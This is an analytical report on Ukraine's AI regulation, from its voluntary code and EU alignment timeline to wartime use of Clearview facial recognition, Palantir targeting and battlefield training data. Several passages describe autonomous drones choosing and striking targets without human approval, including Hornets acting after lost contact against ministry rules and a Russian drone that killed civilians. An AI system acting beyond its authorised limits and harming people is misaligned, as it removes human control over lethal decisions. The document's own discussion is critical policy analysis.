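Reputation only works as a penalty if outsiders can find out who has broken the code. The ministry recognised this and suggested regular voluntary reports or quarterly meetings of the signatories, but it left the choice open and asked readers of the white paper for ideas. In its June 2026 account of the first stage, the ministry gave the number of signatories, which had been 14 since at least December 2025, but did not report how well they had kept their commitments. Fourteen is small compared with the 219 companies in the survey the ministry used, and the companies most willing to sign are probably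 not the ones that most need monitoring.

### International agreements

Ukraine made further non-binding promises abroad. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which countries at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, agreed to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI. It also joined the ministerial statement from the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither document places duties on Ukrainian companies.

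The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, so it is potentially more demanding. It commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or others use AI. Ukraine took part in the negotiations and has signed the convention, although a signature alone does not make a treaty binding. At the April 2024 meeting, EU officials told Ukraine that the convention was no substitute for adopting the EU Act. The convention might have been an easier route, because it lets each state decide how to meet broad obligations.

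### A law that keeps moving

The date of that law has changed several times. In the white paper, the ministry proposed to start drafting as soon as the EU adopted its AI Act, which happened in 2024. A "possible" timeline showed a first draft that year, a draft with 20 percent of the Act in 2026 and one with 50 percent in 2027. Drafting did not start. At an event apparently held in late 2024, the ministry spoke of starting only in 2027, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation is not in hurry*.

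Fedorov defended the slower pace in June 2025 in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025). He said Ukraine had no AI market like the EU's that needed strict regulation and would not adopt European acts word for word. In October, the ministry gave new target dates in *AI regulation* (2025), with a culture of self-regulation by 2027 and alignment of Ukrainian law with EU standards by 2030.

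In July 2025 the ministry started a partnership with EU4Digital, a programme supported by the European Commission, to work out how to bring the EU's AI Act into Ukrainian law. At the end of October Ukraine joined the European AI Board, where EU member states coordinate how they apply the Act. Ukraine has no vote because only EU states can be full members, but its officials can follow the discussions and hear about problems with the Act before they copy it.

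The accession talks then brought the work forward. In March 2026 the European Commission gave Ukraine its conditions for every group of negotiating chapters, including aligning Ukraine's AI law with the EU's, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). In April the government approved a national programme for adapting Ukrainian law that provides for a separate AI law. A working group of more than 100 people, including members of parliament, officials and outside experts, first met in June. The ministry said the group would write the bill during 2026, two years later than the white paper had suggested but a year earlier than the ministry had more recently planned.

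A bill drafted in 2026 may not become law soon. On 30 June 2026, Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, told parliament's digital transformation committee that the government's target for the AI law was December 2028, though an earlier date would be welcome. Another official said parliament could pass the law sooner, but the government had tied the date to the creation of a regulator, which would need time to hire and train people. The same argument about state capacity appeared in the white paper two years earlier. The first stage was supposed to build that capacity, but the regulator still did not exist.

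Officials now plan to expand the existing telecoms regulator into a single digital regulator, which would also take on the duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. AI could be added if the government and parliament agree. The EU does not require a single body, but Kachka argued that Ukraine need not create a new regulator every time an EU act calls for an independent one. Volodymyr Ariev, an opposition member of the committee, wanted to set up the single regulator before separate agencies multiplied and became hard to merge. Using an existing agency would also reduce the cost the ministry had cited as a reason to wait.

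The December 2028 target fits poorly with Ukraine's hopes for membership. Kachka thought Ukraine could realistically finish the negotiations in 2028 and join in 2030, but the conditions for the digital chapter require it to show that it can enforce its AI rules as well as pass them. If parliament adopts the law in December 2028, the regulator will have no record of enforcing it when the talks are due to end.

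### The EU changes its own rules

The EU has agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, Ekonomichna Pravda reports, as part of a package that softens the Act. The delay gives Ukrainian exporters more time. It also supports the ministry's argument for learning from others, since Ukraine would now have to amend its law if it had copied the Act in 2024. But the working group has to draft a bill to match an Act that is still changing.

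Committee members drew opposite lessons from this. Kira Rudyk said many European countries now thought the Act too restrictive, and she wanted a Ukrainian version that did not impose its restrictions on local companies. Viktoriia Podhorna worried that a direct copy of the Act would be out of date by 2028 and would not address problems such as job losses and disinformation. She wanted Ukraine to go somewhat further than the EU and to update its rules as the EU updated its own.

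Kachka gave Rudyk little encouragement, saying that to join, Ukraine had to meet as many EU requirements as possible, preferably all of them. He expected the EU to replace its rules with others rather than drop them. But he saw some freedom in how Ukraine met the requirements. He compared the Act to a power socket, saying Ukraine could design its own model as long as it fitted. Any advantage Ukrainian companies gain from lighter rules would be temporary, because the EU Act will apply directly once Ukraine joins.

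Ferchuk took a similar position before the committee on 20 August, a month after becoming minister. She called the EU's approach very strict and said Ukraine would study it cautiously, but was obliged to write the law and would do so. One of her officials said the working group was going through the bill section by section because it was so long, and did not yet have a version to take forward.

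## AI in the war and the exemption from regulation, 2022 to 2026

When the white paper excluded defence from the planned AI law, Ukrainian officials had already been using AI in the war for more than two years, both at the front and away from it. Police officers, prosecutors and border guards used some of the same tools as the army, which makes it hard to separate military AI from civilian AI.

### Clearview AI

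Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from public websites without asking the people in them. When a user uploads a picture, the software returns matching photographs with links to their source pages, which often give a name and a home town. Days after the invasion, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, offered the tool to Ukraine for free. He showed it to defence officials in early March 2022 and was training 85 members of the National Police two weeks later, according to Bergengruen in *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*. The database already held more than two billion images from Russian social networks, so it worked unusually well on Russian soldiers.

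*Seeing Through the Fog of War*, citing The New York Times, gives an early count of 200 Clearview accounts at five agencies and more than 5,000 searches. By November 2023, more than 1,500 officials at 18 agencies were using Clearview, and the company had recorded at least 350,000 searches.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs used Clearview AI to identify dead Russian soldiers and put their names on a public website, partly to counter Russian denials of heavy losses. Fedorov, then digital minister, said the aim was to inform the families, according to IAPP's *Ukraine uses Clearview AI to identify Russian soldiers killed in invasion*. Prosecutors responsible for Crimea used it to identify more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia and trace 198 abducted Ukrainian children to Russia or occupied territory. Ukrinform's *Facial recognition tool helps Ukraine identify war criminals* reports that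 the State Border Guard Service says it identified more than 10,000 people, including Russian soldiers and people who had taken children to Russia. The State Bureau of Investigation also used the tool to find drug dealers in cases unrelated to the war.

Ukrainian officials credit Clearview with identifying more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, but that total does not show how many matches were wrong. Even at the 99.85 percent accuracy Clearview claims, 350,000 searches would produce about 500 errors, and some of the photographs showed dead men with closed eyes or burned faces. A wrong match could lead a family to believe that a living son was dead, or a soldier at a checkpoint to pursue the wrong person.

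Tetiana Avdieieva, a lawyer at the NGO Digital Security Lab, objects mainly to how Clearview could be used after the war. She told Bergengruen that the authorities could use such an intrusive service against activists, and that Russian forces might seize access to it. Other critics pointed to Ukraine's outdated privacy law and to officials' reluctance to say how long they keep the data. Several European countries, including France and Italy, had found Clearview illegal, so Ukrainian civil-society groups also feared that using it would hurt the country's EU bid. Fedorov gave them more reason to worry in April 2023 by naming customs and banking as areas for further cooperation with the company.

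Ton-That replied that facial recognition saves lives in a war, and that people understand its value when their own life is at stake. He told The Record that Clearview trains its Ukrainian users and that administrators at each agency can audit searches and close accounts. Clearview had not withdrawn anyone's access. These checks could catch an officer who looks up a neighbour, but they offer little protection if an agency's leaders misuse the tool. The case for Clearview is strongest where investigators had no other way to find someone, as with the missing children, and much weaker for ordinary crime, which the police will still be investigating in peacetime.

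### Palantir and the "AI war lab"

Palantir, an American data-analysis company with long ties to US intelligence agencies, arrived in Ukraine soon after Clearview. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, met Zelenskyy in Kyiv in June 2022 and offered to open an office there. The company's software combines satellite images, drone footage and reports from the ground, and gives commanders a list of possible targets. Karp told Bergengruen (2024), in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, that it was responsible for "most of the targeting in Ukraine", though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Ministries also used the software to plan mine clearance and keep schools open, and prosecutors used it to organise evidence of war crimes.

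Ukraine paid Palantir nothing in those years, though partner countries covered some of the cost. In return, the company could develop its products in a large modern war and improve a reputation that its work for US immigration authorities had damaged. Karp said Palantir could do things on the battlefield that it could not do at home. In January 2024 Israel's defence ministry also signed an agreement with the company.

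Ukraine wanted more than free software. Fedorov told Bergengruen that the "big mission" was to make the country "the world's tech R&D lab", and his deputy Borniakov said they had decided to ask for investment instead of donations. So "war lab" was Ukraine's own sales pitch as well as a journalist's phrase. The pitch worked well enough that by late 2023 Ukraine was choosing more carefully which companies could test products at the front. Microsoft, Amazon and Google helped protect government data, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the investors who put more than $10 million into a Ukrainian accelerator for military startups.

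Some American officials thought the companies were taking too much credit. Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in November 2023 that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much". A drone can hit a target without AI, so the later success of drones does not prove him wrong. Rita Konaev of Georgetown University worried about what would happen when the companies' interests no longer matched those of the United States.

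Ukraine has reduced that risk by building its own systems. Ukrainian engineers and soldiers developed most of Delta, the army's battlefield information system, according to The Insider's *General AI*.

### Who chooses the target

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches live video, picks a target and steers until impact. If Russian jamming cuts the connection, the drone usually misses. Ukraine's military and its suppliers have therefore been automating parts of the pilot's job on board the drone.

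The next step is a drone that follows a target a person has chosen. The Hornet, made by Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, compares its camera images with reference images of military equipment, then ranks the possible targets and shows them to the operator. The operator decides which to attack, but can choose only from the targets shown, and the drone then flies the last few hundred metres by itself.

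The last step is a drone that selects its own target, which the Hornet can also do. The Insider reports that a Hornet that loses contact with its base picks a target and attacks instead of aborting. This may explain why *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, describes Hornet strikes on supply routes in June as occurring without human intervention. Russian jamming can therefore determine whether an operator approves a Hornet's strike.

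Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, described an attack that was autonomous from the start. He told New Scientist that ten quadcopters with no connection to any operator attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago. Drones sent afterwards to inspect the area showed that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) calls his statements the only evidence that fully autonomous weapons have killed soldiers.

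According to the same article, the Ministry of Defence's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. A Hornet that chooses a target after losing its connection appears to break these rules. The ministry could argue that the crew made the decision when it sent the drone to an area full of Russian military vehicles, but that would be a loose reading of verification, since nobody would have checked the particular vehicle it hit.

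It is hard to say how common each kind of drone is. The Insider does not report how many Hornets have attacked without an operator's approval, and the official figures cover target recognition. According to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Ministry of Defence says its AI systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. UNITED24 Media puts interceptor drones, some of which use AI, at nearly 30 percent of aerial kills. These figures suggest that AI-assisted drones are routine, but they don't show whether drones that choose their own targets are rare.

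Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the requirement for a human decision is an illusion. He told UNITED24 Media that operators are under constant pressure to defer to a faster system. His objection is partly convincing when software finds most of the targets. But an operator who confirms a strike can still notice an ambulance, and investigators can question that operator if the strike was unlawful. If the drone chose alone, investigators would have to trace the strike back to the people who launched the drone, approved it or trained its model.

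### Training on battlefield data

A model that recognises targets needs many labelled pictures of them, and few countries have as many from a current war as Ukraine. In January 2026 Brave1 and Palantir launched Brave1 Dataroom, where developers train and test models on data the military has collected about Russian aerial threats. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that the first purpose was to help interceptor drones find, classify and destroy Shahed attack drones. By May more than 100 companies were training over 80 models there.

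At launch, only Ukrainian companies could use the Dataroom because the data was sensitive. Developers must pass vetting, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026), and they work inside a secure environment. Public announcements do not specify who owns the rights to the data or what commercial terms Palantir received. These details matter because Palantir also sells its software to other armies.

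Avengers Labs, a separate platform run by the Ministry of Defence, covers much more than air defence. Its roughly five million labelled images, mostly from Delta, show tanks, artillery, drones and individual infantry soldiers. Ukrainian companies gained access in August 2026 and can train models without seeing the sensitive material directly. On 24 August Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access. Livingstone (2026) reported in September, in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, that the platform had since opened to British companies.

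The stated safeguards on both platforms protect the data from leaks and spies. They do not cover how a finished model behaves, such as how often it mistakes a farmer for a soldier. This omission matters a great deal for a model trained to recognise infantry, but hardly at all for one that targets Shahed drones, which carry no people.

### Fedorov's policy and what survived it

Fedorov has been the most prominent Ukrainian advocate of autonomy in weapons. When the Dataroom opened, he argued that Ukraine could not defend itself against thousands of attack drones unless its interceptors could find and engage them largely on their own. He has since gone much further, saying "The world needs security, and only autonomous weapons can provide it." He compared them to nuclear weapons because countries that have them "will be protected". The argument about interceptors is stronger because it concerns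 unmanned targets that arrive faster than people can deal with them, but it has little bearing on whether a drone should choose which people to kill.

As defence minister from January to July 2026, Fedorov tried to use front-line data to develop weapons more quickly. In March the Ministry of Defence opened an AI centre, A1, to analyse combat data, forecast Russian actions and develop autonomous systems. Fedorov also said that month the Ministry of Defence was giving corporate partners real battlefield data to train their models. On 12 May he and Zelenskyy met Karp again in Kyiv, according to UNITED24 Media's *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, and Fedorov presented Ukraine's priorities for defence technology.

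The Insider credits his six months with raising the interception rate for Shahed drones from 83 to 91 percent, which cut the share that got through by almost half, from 17 to 9 percent. AI may have contributed, but Ukraine was also buying far more interceptor drones.

Experts disagreed about whether the policy would survive Fedorov's dismissal. An analyst at the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that investigates the war, told The Insider that many reforms had enough momentum to continue, but others depended on Fedorov's contacts and his ability to win support. The military analyst Kirill Mikhailov thought the change was already irreversible. The data programme so far supports Mikhailov's view, because both the opening of Avengers Labs to Ukrainian companies and the British agreement came after Fedorov left. This is limited evidence, though, since sharing data the army already collects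 is easier than starting something new.

Fedorov turned to private projects, including a fund and a company of his own. In late September he launched the Army of Robots, an initiative to give machines the most dangerous jobs at the front. At the launch he described humanoid robots that would reload a machine gun, replace a battery or install a sensor. The larger plan includes combat. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* (2026) cites Ukrainska Pravda's report that he wanted a humanoid robot to kill a Russian soldier within six months. The initiative's website calls for "full autonomy" and a "Manhattan Project for Physical AI". The Ministry of Defence's rules still prohibit such autonomy, and Fedorov no longer speaks for the state.

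### The argument for exempting defence

In the white paper, the ministry justified the defence exemption by arguing that Russia would not adopt a law limiting military AI, so Ukraine would fight at a disadvantage if it did. The ministry concluded that only international law could make military AI responsible, through a new convention or changes to existing ones, with an effective way to check that states comply. In his foreword, Fedorov wrote that Ukraine should introduce more military AI products rather than limit them.

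Events have supported the ministry's view of Russia. On 6 July 2026, a group of Russian drones guided by AI, with no operator, flew towards fuel canisters near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One went off course and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. The deaths also support limits on such weapons, because they show how one can fail when nobody can call it back.

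Ukraine's own practice is a bigger problem for the ministry's argument. The Ministry of Defence already restricts autonomy, although Russia does not, so the government evidently considers some unilateral limits acceptable. These internal rules give civilians little protection because the military can change or ignore them at will, and UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine has no official policy on the use of autonomous weapons. A defender of the exemption could answer that commanders can change an internal rule overnight if the front requires it, whereas parliament might need months to amend a law. Parliament could still protect civilians better without banning any weapon. It could require developers to measure how often a model mistakes civilians for soldiers, and units to record who approved each launch. Such rules would take time and money, but they might also make the weapons more accurate.

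Military AI is still subject to international humanitarian law despite the exemption. That law requires every army to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions before an attack, and Ukraine must obey it even when Russia does not. Moffett applies it to the Zaporizhzhia strike and concludes that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. So existing law can deal with at least some autonomous attacks.

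Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Ukraine, also requires each state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal. This national duty undercuts the claim that responsible use is possible "only" at the international level. Olha Petriv and Olena Spesyvtseva, lawyers at the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, want Ukrainian rules that divide responsibility for AI decisions between developers, users, providers and the state. They argue for this in *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use* (2025), a paper on AI and national security.

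### Where military AI meets civilian law

The exemption fits EU law because the EU AI Act also excludes purely military systems, so Ukraine can join the EU without regulating its army's AI. But Petriv and Spesyvtseva explain that the Act applies when someone uses a military system for law enforcement, public safety or humanitarian work.

Using Clearview to identify a dead soldier is a military use, or close to one, but using it to find a drug dealer is police work. The Act bans the use of AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own. Once the Act applies in Ukraine, the police will probably have to give up the tool, even if the army can keep it. The same distinction applies to the ministry's sandbox, which accepts defence products alongside products for healthcare and education.

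Some Ukrainian experts want the AI law to cover defence and draw on wartime experience. Oleksii Kostenko, a legal scholar at the National Academy of Legal Sciences, argued in August 2026 that the EU had designed its Act for peacetime, according to the business news site Status. He wants the Ukrainian law to favour technology that makes defence cheaper than attack, such as an interceptor that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a million-dollar missile. He also wants the law to set clear limits on how the authorities use AI, so that wartime technology does not give the state too much power over its citizens. His distinction between defence and attack would be hard to apply to a drone like the Hornet, which defends Ukraine by attacking Russian supply lines.

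### Waiting for a treaty

The convention the ministry called for does not exist. States are still negotiating possible rules for autonomous weapons at the UN but have agreed on nothing binding, and the word "autonomous" remains ambiguous. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told UNITED24 Media that there was clearly a need for clarity. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was dangerously close to letting machines target people on their own.

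A treaty would also bind only the states that joined it. If Russia stayed out, Ukraine would face the same disadvantage that the ministry gave as its reason for rejecting a national law. By that reasoning, Russia would decide whether Ukraine ever accepts new limits. The ministry's defenders can reply that this is the position of a country fighting for its survival. Despite his doubts about human control, Hoskins agrees that a state facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. Schmidt expects the same pressure to spread and has compared it to the race for chemical weapons in the First World War, when states adopted arms they might have preferred to restrict.

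The white paper calls for a convention with rules on responsible use, not a ban. A ban would conflict with Fedorov's belief that only autonomous weapons can provide security, since a government that shared it would have little reason to negotiate such weapons away. A treaty that allowed autonomous interceptors and required a human decision before an attack on people would meet the white paper's request and come close to the Ministry of Defence's present rules. It would not allow the full autonomy that Fedorov now promotes.
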